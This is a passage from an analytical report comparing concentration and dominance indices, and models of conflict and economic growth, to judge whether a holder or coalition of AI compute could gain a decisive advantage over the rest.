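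It is a coarse measure. Like a power index at a majority quota, it has the same value whether the largest holder has 51% or 95%. It also doesn't reflect how many majority coalitions of the smallest size there are. If two holders have 26% each and 48 have 1% each, the only pair with a majority is the two largest rivals. If one holder has 49% and 17 have 3% each, the leader can form a majority with any of the 17. The value is two in both cases, but the 49% holder is much closer to controlling the outcome. In *Measuring the power to monopolize*, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin built an index for whole industries that accounts for both the number and the size of minimal winning coalitions, which are those that would lose if any member left.

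### Three dominance indices from competition economics

The economist John Kwoka proposed an index in 1977 that adds up the squared gaps between successive shares, written as fractions:

D = (s₁ − s₂)² + (s₂ − s₃)² + … + (sₙ₋₁ − sₙ)²

The index measures each firm's size advantage over the next largest, so it is zero for any number of equal firms. X has a single gap of 50 points and an index of 0.25. Y has an index of 0.04, which comes entirely from the gap between the third and fourth holders. For anyone interested in the leader, it is a weakness that gaps lower in the ranking can raise the index. Shares of 49, 49 and 2% give 0.22, close to the value for X, although the two largest holders are equal.

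Pascual García Alba Iduñate, a member of Mexico's competition commission, designed his index around mergers. The HHI rises with every merger, but he argued that two medium-sized firms might compete better with a dominant firm after joining forces. García Alba Iduñate, in *A Size Dominance Index for Market Structure Analysis* (1994), first calculates each firm's contribution to the HHI and then takes an HHI of the contributions. With H for the HHI on a scale from 0 to 1,

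hᵢ = sᵢ² / H

P = h₁² + … + hₙ² = (s₁⁴ + … + sₙ⁴) / H²

In X, the leader contributes 97% of the HHI, so P is 0.93. In Y, the three large holders contribute 32% each, and P is 0.31. When all firms are equal in size, P equals the HHI.

García Alba Iduñate proved that any transfer of share to the largest firm raises P. He also proved that if the largest firm has more than half of the market, P exceeds 0.5 and any merger that leaves out that firm lowers P. In his example, a 60% firm has two rivals with 20% each. When the rivals merge, the HHI rises from 4,400 to 5,200, but P falls from 0.69 to 0.57. If the leader has only 40% and its two 30% rivals merge, P rises from 0.36 to 0.57 because the merged firm becomes the dominant one.

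He also tried the index on shares close to those of a real Mexican market: 25, 20, 15, 15, 10, 10 and 5%. Merging the two smallest firms would raise the HHI from 1,700 to 1,800, enough to cause concern under the American guidelines of the time. He found that concern unconvincing because four firms would still be at least as large as the merged one. P would fall slightly, from 0.233 to 0.220. He proposed that the authority normally allow a merger if it left P at or below 0.25. The Mexican commission published its concentration indices in 1998. According to Mondaq, the commission later reviewed them, held a public consultation, and in May 2015 dropped the dominance index but kept the HHI.

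For compute, the main drawback of P is that it discards the leader's absolute size. Suppose one holder has 5% and 9,500 others have 0.01% each. P is 0.93, as in X, because the 5% holder accounts for nearly all of a very small HHI. A value of 0.5 or less rules out a majority holder, but a higher value does not prove there is one.

Melnik, Shy and Stenbacka (2008), in *Assessing market dominance*, wanted a test for an individual firm, where the HHI describes a whole industry. Their test compares the leader's share with a threshold that depends on the top two shares:

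threshold = ½ × [1 − γ(s₁² − s₂²)]

The parameter γ is larger when new firms find it harder to enter. The threshold is 50% when the top two firms have equal shares, and it falls as the gap between them widens. With γ set to 1, X has a threshold of 36.5%, which its leader exceeds. Y has a threshold of 50%, which no holder reaches.

The leader's share appears on both sides of the comparison, so finding the lowest share that counts as dominant takes some algebra. With γ at 1 and negligible rivals, it is √2 − 1, or 41.4%. A holder of that size has a Shapley–Shubik index of 0.71 in the oceanic game. If γ is still 1 but the runner-up has 30%, the lowest dominant share rises to 44.6%. If γ is 2 and the rivals are negligible, it falls to 36.6%. Shares alone do not determine γ, so whether a holder of 40% is dominant depends on a judgement about how easily others could catch up.

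The threshold also uses the legal concept of dominance, which is weaker than a decisive strategic advantage. Compass Lexecon (2025) describes a dominant supplier as one that can behave to an appreciable extent independently of its competitors and customers. A firm can have this independence without being able to overpower any of them.

| Measure | Market X | Market Y |
|---|---|---|
| Leader-to-runner-up ratio | 26 | 1 |
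| Leader against all others combined | 1.08 | 0.43 |
| Smallest majority coalition | 1 | 2 |
| Kwoka's index | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| García Alba's index | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Melnik–Shy–Stenbacka threshold, γ = 1 | 36.5%, exceeded | 50%, not reached |

All six measures treat X as the more dominated market.

### Shannon entropy

Entropy gives the opposite ranking. Claude Shannon introduced it in 1948 as a measure of uncertainty in communication. For shares written as fractions,

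E = −(s₁ log s₁ + … + sₙ log sₙ)

E is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. It is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the holder of a randomly chosen chip, using the most efficient questions. X has an entropy of 3.2 bits and Y has 1.9.

*Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) stresses that entropy measures uncertainty, and that its exponential is an effective number. If entropy E is calculated with base-2 logarithms, the effective number is 2^E, which is the number of equal-sized holders that would give the same entropy. By this measure X has 9.2 effective holders and Y has 3.7, so X appears much less concentrated even though it has a majority holder.

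The reason is that entropy gives more weight to small holders. Bikker and Haaf (2002), in *Measures of competition and concentration in the banking industry*, write concentration indices as weighted sums of shares, w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ. In the HHI, each holder's weight is its own share, so a percentage point held by X's leader counts 26 times as much as a point held by one of the others. In entropy, the weight is log(1/s), so a point held by one of X's small holders counts six times as much as a point held by the leader. The small holders contribute 85% of X's entropy but only 3% of its HHI. In the guessing game, one question establishes whether the chip belongs to the leader, and the remaining questions are needed to tell the 24 small holders apart.

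This makes entropy sensitive to the part of the data that is usually worst. For example, an analyst might know that X's leader has 52% but not who holds the other 48%.

| Holders of the remaining 48% | Effective number, entropy | Effective number, HHI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 24 | 9.2 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 55 | 3.7 |

With a longer tail of small holders, the entropy figure would grow without limit, but the HHI figure could never exceed 3.7. Small holders matter if they can unite, though a thousand would presumably find that harder than two dozen.

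Dividing entropy by the logarithm of the number of holders gives relative entropy, which is 1 when all holders have equal shares. It is 0.69 for X and 0.95 for Y, so it is correctly lower for the more uneven market, X. But it still depends on how many tiny holders the analyst lists. With 1,000 small holders in X, relative entropy falls to 0.58.

Entropy has an advantage in some settings. *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* (2025) prefers it for comparing highly decentralised systems, because the HHI becomes very small as the number of participants grows. Converting the HHI to an effective number removes much of that difficulty. X and Y have equal HHIs but very different entropies, so the study is wrong to describe the two measures as inversely proportional.

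### From the count of holders to the leader's share

Alfréd Rényi, a Hungarian mathematician, generalised Shannon's entropy in 1961 by adding a parameter, the order q, which sets how much the large shares count:

E_q = log(s₁^q + … + sₙ^q) / (1 − q)

The corresponding effective number is

N_q = (s₁^q + … + sₙ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

Ecologists call these effective numbers Hill numbers, after Mark Hill, who introduced them in 1973 as measures of diversity. Tom Leinster's *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) notes that economists have used the reciprocals of Hill numbers to measure concentration.

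Several familiar measures are special cases. At order 0, every share raised to the power 0 is 1, so N₀ counts the holders. At order 1 the formula divides by zero, but as q approaches 1, N_q approaches the exponential of Shannon entropy. At order 2, N₂ is the effective number from the HHI. As q grows without limit, the largest term dominates the sum and N_q approaches 1/s₁, which depends only on the leader's share. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) makes the same contrast for species, where order 0 gives rare species the same importance as any other and infinite order ignores them.

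| Order | Equivalent measure | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | number of holders | 25 | 4 |
| 1 | Shannon entropy | 9.2 | 3.7 |
| 2 | HHI | 3.57 | 3.57 |
| 3 | sum of cubed shares | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| Infinity | leader's share | 1.92 | 3.33 |

X appears less concentrated than Y at every order below 2 in the table and more concentrated at every order above it. Choosing an index from this family therefore means choosing how heavily to weight the largest holder. Bajo Rubio and Salas (1999) showed that changes in any of these indices split into a change in inequality and a change in the number of firms, and the difference between X and Y splits the same way. Inequality reduces X's effective number of holders from 25 by 63% at order 1 and by 86% at order 2, while it reduces Y's from four by only 7% and 11%. X's greater inequality only partly offsets its larger number of holders at order 1 but offsets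 it exactly at order 2.

It is possible to work out how reliably each order detects a majority holder. If the leader has more than half, the sum of the powers must exceed (1/2)^q. For orders above 1, it follows that

N_q < 2^(q/(q − 1))

N_q is also never smaller than 1/s₁, so a value below 2 at any order means there is a majority holder. Between 2 and the upper limit, there may or may not be one.

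| Order | Range in which a majority holder is possible but not certain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and above, with no upper limit |
| 2 | 2 to 4 |
| 3 | 2 to 2.83 |
| 10 | 2 to 2.16 |
| Infinity | none |

The row for order 2 repeats the earlier bounds on the HHI, 5,000 and 2,500. Order 1 has no upper limit, so no Shannon entropy is high enough to rule out a majority holder. Higher orders narrow the range, but the index then becomes little more than an indirect measure of the leader's share, which an analyst can read directly from the data.

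The leader's share alone also doesn't show whether a few holders can form a majority. A market with one 30% holder and 70 holders of 1% has the same value as Y at infinite order, 3.33. But two holders can form a majority in Y, while the leader of the other market would need 21 partners.

### Axioms of concentration, and why dominance measures break them

Some economists have tried to choose among indices by listing the properties that a good one should have. Leslie Hannah and John Kay proposed seven in 1977. Latreille and Mackley, in *Using Excel to Illustrate Hannah and Kay's Concentration Axioms*, report that economists generally regard four of them as the most important:

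- If the combined share of the largest one, two, three and so on is always greater in one market than in another, that market should rank as more concentrated.
- A transfer of sales from a smaller firm to a larger one should raise measured concentration.
- The entry of a firm smaller than the existing average should lower it.
- A merger should raise it.

The other three concern random switching by customers, the scale of entry and random growth. David Encaoua and Alexis Jacquemin gave a related set of conditions in 1980. The order in which the firms are listed must not affect the index, a transfer to a larger firm must not lower it, and for a fixed number of firms it must be lowest when the firms are equal.

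Both the HHI and Shannon entropy satisfy the main conditions, if lower entropy is read as higher concentration, but they rank X and Y differently. The ranking condition does not determine which is more concentrated, because X's largest holder has a larger share than Y's (52% against 30%) but its two largest together have a smaller share (54% against 60%). Latreille and Mackley explain that the ranking then depends on the weight an index gives to large and small firms. The axioms do not specify this weighting, which is the choice that matters for a decisive advantage.

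The Gini coefficient can fail the entry condition, as it may have done in the data of Cen and colleagues. The dominance measures, by contrast, break the merger condition on purpose. García Alba's example of a 60% leader whose two rivals merge shows the difference:

| Measure | Shares 60, 20, 20 | Shares 60, 40 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHI | 4,400 | 5,200 | more concentrated |
| Effective number, entropy | 2.6 | 2.0 | more concentrated |
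| Leader-to-runner-up ratio | 3 | 1.5 | less dominated |
| Kwoka's index | 0.16 | 0.04 | less dominated |
| García Alba's index | 0.69 | 0.57 | less dominated |
| Melnik–Shy–Stenbacka threshold, γ = 1 | 34% | 40% | harder to exceed |
| Smallest majority coalition | 1 | 1 | none |

The example also violates the transfer condition if the merger is treated as a gradual transfer from one rival to the other. García Alba Iduñate accepts that his index is not, strictly speaking, a measure of concentration. The smallest majority coalition never moves in the wrong direction after a merger, but it often does not move. A leader's power index can also break the merger condition. A 40% holder facing an ocean has an index of 0.67, which drops to zero if the ocean unites.

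Breaking the condition makes sense when the concern is one holder overpowering the others, because an alliance of its rivals may stop it. But the same alliance can create a second contender. Suppose the shares are 45, 25, 20 and 10%, and the second and third holders merge. The leader-to-runner-up ratio falls from 1.8 to 1, but that does not make the outcome safe, because two holders now have 45% each and either needs only the 10% holder's support for a majority. García Alba's index rises slightly, from 0.47 to 0.48.

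Adding further axioms is unlikely to settle the choice. Kvålseth (2022), in *Measurement of market (industry) concentration based on value validity*, proposes one that would make differences between index values meaningful, and finds that the HHI fails it. *The Herfindahl Index in Theory and Practice* rejects this approach, arguing that an index is useful because theory or evidence links it to the outcome of interest, and that its mathematical properties cannot supply that link. This seems right, and it applies equally to measures that break the axioms. García Alba Iduñate could appeal to Cournot models in which mergers of small firms sometimes improve welfare, but those models concern output and prices. Whether merging makes two small holders of compute harder to overpower depends on how fighting strength grows with size.

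## Models of conflict: which coalition can overpower the rest

No rule binds the holders of compute to a majority decision, so holding a majority of the chips matters only if the holders could defeat or dispossess everyone else. Political scientists and economists have modelled such struggles among states, members of a junta and owners of wealth. The models differ on when a majority is enough to win, and in each a different feature of the distribution decides the outcome.

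### A balance of power among states

Niou and Ordeshook (1986), in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, assumed that each state holds some amount of a divisible resource, which it uses to fight. Any coalition with more than half of the total can absorb the other states. Leaders want more of the resource, but they care about their state's survival first.

Ordeshook, Niou and Rose define the theory's two kinds of stability in a later book. System stability means that no state risks losing its sovereignty. Resource stability means that holdings change only because some economies grow faster than others.

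A state is essential if it belongs to at least one minimal winning coalition, meaning a coalition that would lose its majority if any member left. In a majority game, a state is essential exactly when it is not a dummy. The main result is that a system is stable, meaning every state survives, if and only if every state is essential. In market Y, where the shares are 30, 30, 30 and 10%, the three large holders are essential and the 10% holder is not, so the model predicts that the others will absorb it.

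An essential state can save itself by giving resources to one of the states threatening it. Suppose A has 40%, B has 35% and C has 25%, and A and B threaten to divide C's holding. C can respond by giving 10 points to A, which leaves A with exactly half and C with 15%. A is then evenly matched with B and C together, so neither side can beat the other. A could win with the help of either B or C, but neither has a reason to help, because A would then have more than half and could take the helper's resources next. A loses little by accepting C's offer, because B would never have agreed to a division that left A with more than half.

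A dummy cannot save itself this way, because if part of its holding were enough to bring the largest state up to half, the two together would have more than half and the dummy would be pivotal. Some essential states, such as each of five equal states, are also too small to use this method, but they can offer to join a different majority against one of the states that threaten them. Holdings stop moving only when one state has exactly half.

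All that matters, therefore, is whether a holder's power index is zero or positive. When the shares change from 39, 30, 21 and 10% to 41, 30, 19 and 10%, the smallest holder goes from dummy to essential. Oddly, the leader's gain protects its weakest rival, even though the HHI rises.

In *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1990) rebuilt the theory as a noncooperative game, in which nothing outside the game enforces agreements. They found conditions under which a balance of power keeps every state sovereign. They claimed only that at least one such world exists, and compared it to the frictionless planes of introductory physics. By then, Ordeshook and colleagues had extended the original theory to economic growth, preventive war, the costs of war and geography.

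Whether a transfer can be reversed seems important for compute. C survives because its gift to A is permanent. A holder of chips could quickly give another holder remote access, but could also withdraw it, and a gift that C can take back would not keep A at half.

### Pillage when wealth is the only power

In *Majority rule with dollar voting* (Jordan 2001), a player's wealth is also its voting strength, and any coalition with more than half of the wealth can take everything. The only distributions safe from every attack are those in which one player owns everything or two players own half each. Game theorists call the set of safe distributions the core.

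Players who look ahead may leave other distributions alone as well. Jordan used the stable set, a concept from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Players cannot overturn one distribution in a stable set in favor of another in the set, but they can overturn any distribution outside it in favor of at least one inside. Jordan's game has exactly one stable set. It contains the distributions in which one player has half of the wealth, and those that divide the wealth equally among a number of players that is a power of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on).

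If four players are equal, three of them could rob the fourth and have a third of the wealth each. But any two of the three could then rob the other and finish with half each, after which neither could attack. Each of the three might be the second victim, which deters them from the first robbery. Three equal players have no such deterrent, because two of them can rob the third and go straight to half each.

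Jordan (2006), in *Pillage and property*, extended the idea to a class of pillage games, in which any coalition can rob a less powerful one without cost or risk. Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara (2023), in *Asymmetric majority pillage games*, state the exact rule, which compares the total power of everyone who would gain from a change with the total power of everyone who would lose. Anyone whose holding would stay the same takes no part.

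The 2006 rule allows holders to stay neutral, which the voting games leave out, and this changes the results. Suppose A has 50%, B has 30% and C has 20%. Under the 2001 rule this is stable, because B has no majority without A. Under the 2006 rule, if A stands aside, B can take C's 20% because 30 exceeds 20, leaving A and B with half each. If power depends only on wealth, checking each possible move among three holders leaves three stable patterns: one holder with everything, two with half each, or one with half and two with a quarter each. *Sufficient conditions for unique stable sets in three agent pillage games* (Rowat and Kerber, 2014) confirms that the stable set is unique in this case.

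Pairwise comparisons matter more when other holders stay neutral. A holder then needs only to be larger than the one it attacks, so a leader-to-runner-up ratio barely above 1 is enough for a first attack. Bystanders who think ahead might not stay neutral, since each attack makes the leader stronger.

Holders of compute also have armies, populations and other sources of strength. Kerber and colleagues add a fixed strength vᵢ to each holder's wealth, with total wealth set to 1. Holder i can then own all the wealth safely only if

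vᵢ + 1 ≥ the sum of the others' fixed strengths

With three holders that each have a fixed strength of 0.6, a sole owner of the compute has 1.6 against the others' 1.2 and is safe. If each has a fixed strength of 1.2, the sole owner has 2.2 against 2.4, and the others can dispossess it. In this model, even a monopoly of compute is decisive only if compute outweighs everything else that the rivals could combine. An even split between two holders is also fragile. It belongs to the core only if no third party has any strength of its own, because a third party with any strength could join one holder and overpower the other.

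Kerber and colleagues also find that three-holder games with unequal fixed strengths often have no stable set, so the theory gives no prediction for them. *Pillage games with multiple stable sets* (MacKenzie, Kerber and Rowat, 2015) shows that larger games may have several stable sets when some players are inherently stronger than others. Jordan's list of distributions therefore depends heavily on the assumption that only wealth determines power.

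### Coalitions that survive their own victory

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, 2008) examines what allies do to one another after they win. In its model, each person has a fixed amount of power and cannot transfer it. Any group with more than half of the remaining power can eliminate everyone else. The same contest then starts again among the winners, and no one can make a binding promise to spare an ally. Each person wants to survive and to have as large a share of the surviving group's power as possible.

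A coalition has to win and then hold together. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin call a coalition self-enforcing if no smaller group within it both has more power than the rest of the coalition and is self-enforcing itself. In their model, the ruling coalition is the self-enforcing winning coalition with the least total power, which may include everyone.

Suppose three people have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two can overpower the third, but the stronger member of each pair has more than half of the pair's power and would then remove the weaker. The weaker member would therefore refuse to join, so no pair forms and all three survive.

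Now add a fourth person with a power of 10. The total is 22, so a coalition needs more than 11.

| Winning coalition | Combined power | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and one other | 13 to 15 | 10 outweighs its partner and removes it |
| 10 and two others | 17 to 19 | 10 outweighs both partners and removes them |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 12 | nobody outweighs the other two, so the coalition lasts |
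| all four | 22 | 3, 4 and 5 outweigh 10 and remove it |

The three weaker people expel the strongest, because theirs is the only winning coalition that lasts.

Voting-power indices give a very different result. The strongest person has a Shapley–Shubik index of one half, and the others have one sixth each. Six coalitions of the others would win if the strongest person joined, but that person could then eliminate the other members, so they should refuse the alliance. The index counts these victories as ordinary wins, so all of the strongest person's apparent power comes from alliances that the others have no reason to enter. In any winning pair with unequal members, the stronger member can likewise eliminate the weaker once everyone else is gone.

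In this model, the leader can go from being in the most danger just below half of the total to having complete control just above it. If the strongest person had 13 instead of the example's 10, the total would be 25, and they could eliminate the other three alone. This abrupt change is a stronger reason to use a majority quota than any that power indices provide, because the index of a single large holder among many small ones rises gradually towards 1.

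The leader is safe if its rivals cannot trust each other. Suppose four people have powers of 2, 3, 6 and 10. The three weaker people together have 11 of the 21 and could expel the leader. But the person with 6 would then have more than half of the remaining power and would remove the other two, so those two refuse to join and all four survive. When the leader among four holders has a little less than half of the power, the important statistic is the runner-up's share of the remaining power. Standard dominance ratios would treat a strong runner-up as a check on the leader, but here it prevents the opposition from forming.

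Small differences in power can also change which groups last. If members have nearly equal powers and no two combinations tie, the lasting groups, worked out upwards from a single member, have 1, 3, 7 and 15 members. If the powers are exactly equal, the sizes are 1, 2, 4 and 8, as in Jordan's game, because neither member of an equal pair outweighs the other. Estimates of compute are much too rough to tell the two cases apart.

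In Niou and Ordeshook's model, the person with 10 would survive. All four people are essential, and the person with 10 could give 6 units to the person with 5, who would then have exactly half the total. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model does not allow this because power cannot be transferred between people. Pairs also become stable if the partners can bind themselves, for example by merging or by placing their chips under one government. Whether a winning pair of compute holders is a threat or a temporary arrangement therefore depends on contracts and chains of command.

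### When the stronger side only has better odds

In all of these models, the stronger side wins for certain. Economists who study lobbying, lawsuits and war more often use a contest success function, a formula that converts each side's resources into its probability of winning. Gordon Tullock proposed the standard one in 1980:

pᵢ = xᵢ^r / (x₁^r + … + xₙ^r)

Here xᵢ is the resources contestant i commits, and the exponent r sets how strongly the outcome favours the larger side. Between two contestants, the odds of the first winning are (x₁/x₂)^r, so the ratio of their resources is the natural statistic. The odds are the same whether they have 40% and 20% of the world total or 4% and 2%.

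| Resources of the two sides | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 to 48 | 52% | 54% | 60% |
| 2 to 1 | 67% | 80% | 97% |
| 10 to 1 | 91% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The percentages are the larger side's chance of winning. The first row describes the leader of market X, who has 52% of the total, against all the others united. Under a power index, that leader is a dictator, but with an exponent of 1 or 2 it has little better than an even chance. A side's chance of winning rises smoothly through 50% as its share passes one half. A 2-to-1 lead is a moderate advantage at an exponent of 1 and close to decisive at 5. As the exponent grows without limit, the larger side's chance approaches certainty, so the majority rule of the voting games is a limiting case of this model.

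The exponent r also determines whether rivals gain by allying against a leader. Suppose a leader with 40 units faces two rivals with 20 each. If r is 1, an alliance doesn't change the leader's chance of winning, which is 50% here. If r is 2, an alliance lowers it from 67% to 50%. An exponent above 1 therefore supports using dominance measures that fall when a leader's rivals merge.

If the exponent is 2 and every holder fights alone, a holder's chance of winning is its squared share divided by the sum of all the squared shares, which is the fraction of the HHI that it contributes. X and Y have the same HHI, but the leader in X has a 97% chance of winning, while each 30% holder in Y has a 32% chance.

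Hirshleifer, in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that success might depend on the difference between resources and not on their ratio. Between two sides this gives a logistic curve:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x₁ − x₂)))

The constant k sets how much each unit of the gap affects the odds. With k at 0.1, a side with 20 units has a 73% chance against a side with 10. If both grow tenfold, to 200 and 100, the stronger side's chance rises above 99.9%, whereas in Tullock's formula it would not change. The measures in the earlier sections would not change either, because they all depend on shares or ratios and not on the total. If conflict over compute followed the difference form, the danger of one side overpowering the other could therefore grow every year while the HHI, the power indices and the leader-to-runner-up ratio all stayed constant.

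Theory can narrow the choice of formula. *Contest success functions* (Skaperdas, 1996) derives both the ratio and difference forms from axioms. The key axiom, a form of independence from irrelevant alternatives, roughly means that the relative chances of two contestants do not depend on the efforts of others. The ratio form follows if multiplying everyone's effort by the same factor leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the difference form follows if adding the same amount to everyone's effort does so. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya survey four kinds of derivation and find that all four can produce the additive family, which includes Tullock's formula. This family therefore has wide theoretical support, but an exponent for compute would have to come from evidence about actual contests.

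### Lanchester's square law and the squares in the HHI

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, analysed battles of attrition in *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916). With modern weapons, he reasoned, every member of a force can fire at the enemy at once, so each side loses members at a rate proportional to the size of the other. For forces of size A and B with equally effective weapons,

dA/dt = −cB and dB/dt = −cA

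Multiplying the first equation by A and the second by B gives −cAB in both cases. A² and B² therefore fall at the same rate, and A² − B² stays constant. If A is larger, it destroys B and has √(A² − B²) members left.

A force can use its survivors from one battle against the next enemy. Lanchester gave the example of an army of 50,000 that fights armies of 40,000 and 30,000 in turn. Since 5² = 4² + 3², the two sides are exactly matched, even though the divided side has 20,000 more soldiers.

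Applying this to a list of shares requires an inference that goes beyond Lanchester. Suppose the largest holder fights its rivals one after another, with no pause to rebuild. After the first fight it has √(s₁² − s₂²), after the second √(s₁² − s₂² − s₃²), and so on. It defeats all of them if

s₁² > s₂² + … + sₙ²

Adding s₁² to both sides gives 2s₁² > HHI, so the leader can overpower its divided rivals if its squared share is more than half of the HHI. The order of the fights does not affect the result.

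This gives squared shares a meaning in conflict that is unrelated to prices. However, the level of the HHI is still a poor guide to who would win. X and Y have the same HHI, but X's leader would win with 51 of its 52 points left, while a large holder in Y could not beat even the other two. A 10% holder would also beat 90 holders of 1% each, because its squared share is 100 and theirs add up to 90. The HHI in that case is only 190, which competition authorities would consider extremely unconcentrated.

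García Alba's index, the sum of the squares of these contributions, is a partial test of whether the leader accounts for more than half of the HHI. The leader does if the index is above 0.5 and does not if it is 0.25 or less. By coincidence, 0.25 is also the limit he proposed for mergers. The index doesn't depend on the leader's absolute size, but this does no harm here because the rivals fight one at a time.

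If rivals unite, their strength is the square of their combined share, which is larger than the sum of their squared shares. A 40% holder facing three rivals with 20% each beats them if they fight separately, since 1,600 exceeds 1,200, but loses if they unite, since 1,600 is less than 3,600. To beat a united opposition, a holder with share s₁ therefore needs an ordinary majority, s₁ > 1 − s₁.

The four people with powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10 show how far the models diverge on a single distribution:

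| Model | Fate of the holder of 10 |
|---|---|
| Niou and Ordeshook | survives, as do the others |
| Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin | the other three expel it |
| Tullock, exponent 2, rivals separate | wins with a probability of 67% |
| Tullock, exponent 2, rivals united | wins with a probability of 41% |
| Lanchester, rivals one at a time | defeats all three, with 7.1 left |
| Lanchester, rivals united | loses, and the rivals have 6.6 left |

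Lanchester also described a linear law for fighting in which numbers bring no extra advantage, such as a series of duels. Under this law, A − B stays constant, so a leader needs more than half of the total even against rivals who fight separately. The square law may poorly describe a contest over compute, because it assumes that a holder can use all its strength at once, that it fights its rivals one at a time and that nobody rebuilds. The leader would need less compute than the square law implies if it could capture chips intact, and more if its rivals could rebuild quickly.

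### What a majority quota assumes

A quota of one half fits a contest over compute only when a coalition's strength is proportional to its total compute, the larger side almost always wins, and every holder takes a side. A coalition needs less compute if some holders stay neutral, and more if chance affects the outcome or the defence has an advantage.

The models let us derive other quotas from stated assumptions. If attackers need k times the defenders' strength, the quota is k/(k + 1), which is two thirds for a 2-to-1 requirement and three quarters for the 3-to-1 ratio that soldiers traditionally quote. The quota could also be the share that gives a coalition a 90% chance of beating everyone else combined, which in Tullock's formula requires 9^(1/r) times the resources of the rest.

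| Exponent r | Share needed for a 90% chance | Small partners that X's leader needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 19 |
| 2 | 75% | 12 |
| 5 | 61% | 5 |
| No limit | just over 50% | 0 |

A 52% holder acting alone therefore has a decisive advantage only if size almost entirely determines who wins. An analyst without an estimate of the exponent could calculate power indices at several of these quotas, and should distrust any conclusion that holds only at a quota of one half. Even then, the indices do not show whether the coalition would stay together after winning.

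These models all describe armies, wealth or politics, and nobody has established that compute converts into force in any of the ways they assume. Unlike a soldier, a chip contributes force only indirectly, by running software that finds a weakness in a network, designs a weapon or directs a drone. A second million chips may add much less or much more force than the first million. Chips also sit in buildings that a rival with few chips of its own could bomb or cut off from electricity. Most benefits of compute arrive later, as revenue or better models, so a holder that could not win a fight today might use its lead to grow until it could.

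## Models of growth and racing: when a lead widens

A leader that grows faster than everyone else combined might never need to fight. Two recent analyses examine when this could happen. Both model whole economies, so applying them to chips assumes that compute drives growth.

### A 1.2-to-1 lead under three growth rules

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) begins with ordinary exponential growth. If the American and British economies both grow by 3% a year, the American one stays about eight times as large. Davidson expects this to change after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work a human can. A country could then use its output to build AI systems and robots, whose labour would produce more output. Growth would speed up as an economy expanded, so the larger of two separate economies would grow faster. Davidson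 acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

A rule with a single exponent covers both patterns:

dY/dt = kYᵖ

Y is a holder's size, k is a constant and p is the growth exponent. The percentage growth rate is kYᵖ⁻¹, so the ratio R of a larger holder A to a smaller holder B changes at the rate

(1/R) dR/dt = k(Aᵖ⁻¹ − Bᵖ⁻¹)

This is positive when p is above 1, zero when p is 1 and negative when p is below 1. Davidson's charts use an exponent of 2. For a compute holder, p would be above 1 if a bigger stock earned more per chip, and below 1 if each extra chip earned less.

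In the table, A starts at 1.2 and B at 1. With k at 0.3, B initially grows by 30% a year under every rule.

| Exponent p | Ratio at start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 2.5 years | HHI after 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.17 | 1.15 | 1.14 | 5,022 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 5,041 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.31 | 1.71 | 3.00 | 6,250 |

All three cases start with an HHI of 5,041. The leader has more than half of the compute throughout, so at a majority quota its power index is 1 in every cell of the table. With an exponent of 2, the leader's size becomes infinite after 2.8 years, so the rule can describe growth only until some limit slows it.

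The difference between two competitors can grow while the ratio between them shrinks. With an exponent of 0.5, the difference between A and B rises from 0.20 to 0.27 over the same 2.5 years. If success in conflict depended on differences, as in Hirshleifer's logistic formula, the leader's odds would improve even as its rival caught up in relative terms.

Davidson also explains the widening ratio by measuring the lead in years. At 3% growth, an economy 50% larger than another is about 14 years ahead of it. If both follow the same accelerating path, the leader stays 14 years ahead. But once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, and the leader is 128 times as large.

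### Trade brings back the majority threshold

The basic argument favours the largest country only if the others grow separately. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If the remaining countries trade with one another, they form a single economy with 75% and outgrow the United States. Davidson therefore concludes that a country or trading bloc must start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The same threshold of one half applies to a leader's share of total strength under Lanchester's square law when its rivals unite.

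Davidson thinks an AI leader could reach that threshold. Britain's share of world output rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, its ratio to the rest would go from 1:3 to 8:3, or about 73% of the total. The comparison is loose because Britain took four centuries and started from a tiny share.

A bloc might already qualify. Davidson's rough figures are 25% for the United States, 15% for the European Union, 4% for Japan, 3% for the United Kingdom, 2% for Canada and 1.5% for Australia. They add up to 50.5%, so the bloc would lose its majority if any member left, even Australia. This makes it a minimal winning coalition in voting theory, although the figures are too imprecise to rely on a margin of half a percentage point.

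No country makes everything it needs, so a country that left world trade would lose output. Davidson imagines a break that cuts every country's output to a third, which leaves their shares of world output unchanged, but unequal losses would change them. For example, if a country with 60% of world output lost two thirds of it while the others lost half of theirs, its output would equal that of the others combined. Davidson considers gradual separation more likely than a sudden break, and thinks a leader able to leave could use the threat of leaving to negotiate better terms.

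Davidson takes diffusion, the spread of technology to followers, much more seriously. Followers can copy what a leader has to discover. He argues that OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made similar systems easier to reproduce, and that companies can train their own models on the outputs of any AI they can buy access to. American AI companies would also compete to sell their services to foreign factories. Since most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, much of the new technology would end up there too. Davidson concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop diffusion. He thinks an alliance extending its export controls, or a small group that had seized a government, would be more likely to make that effort than a democracy acting alone.

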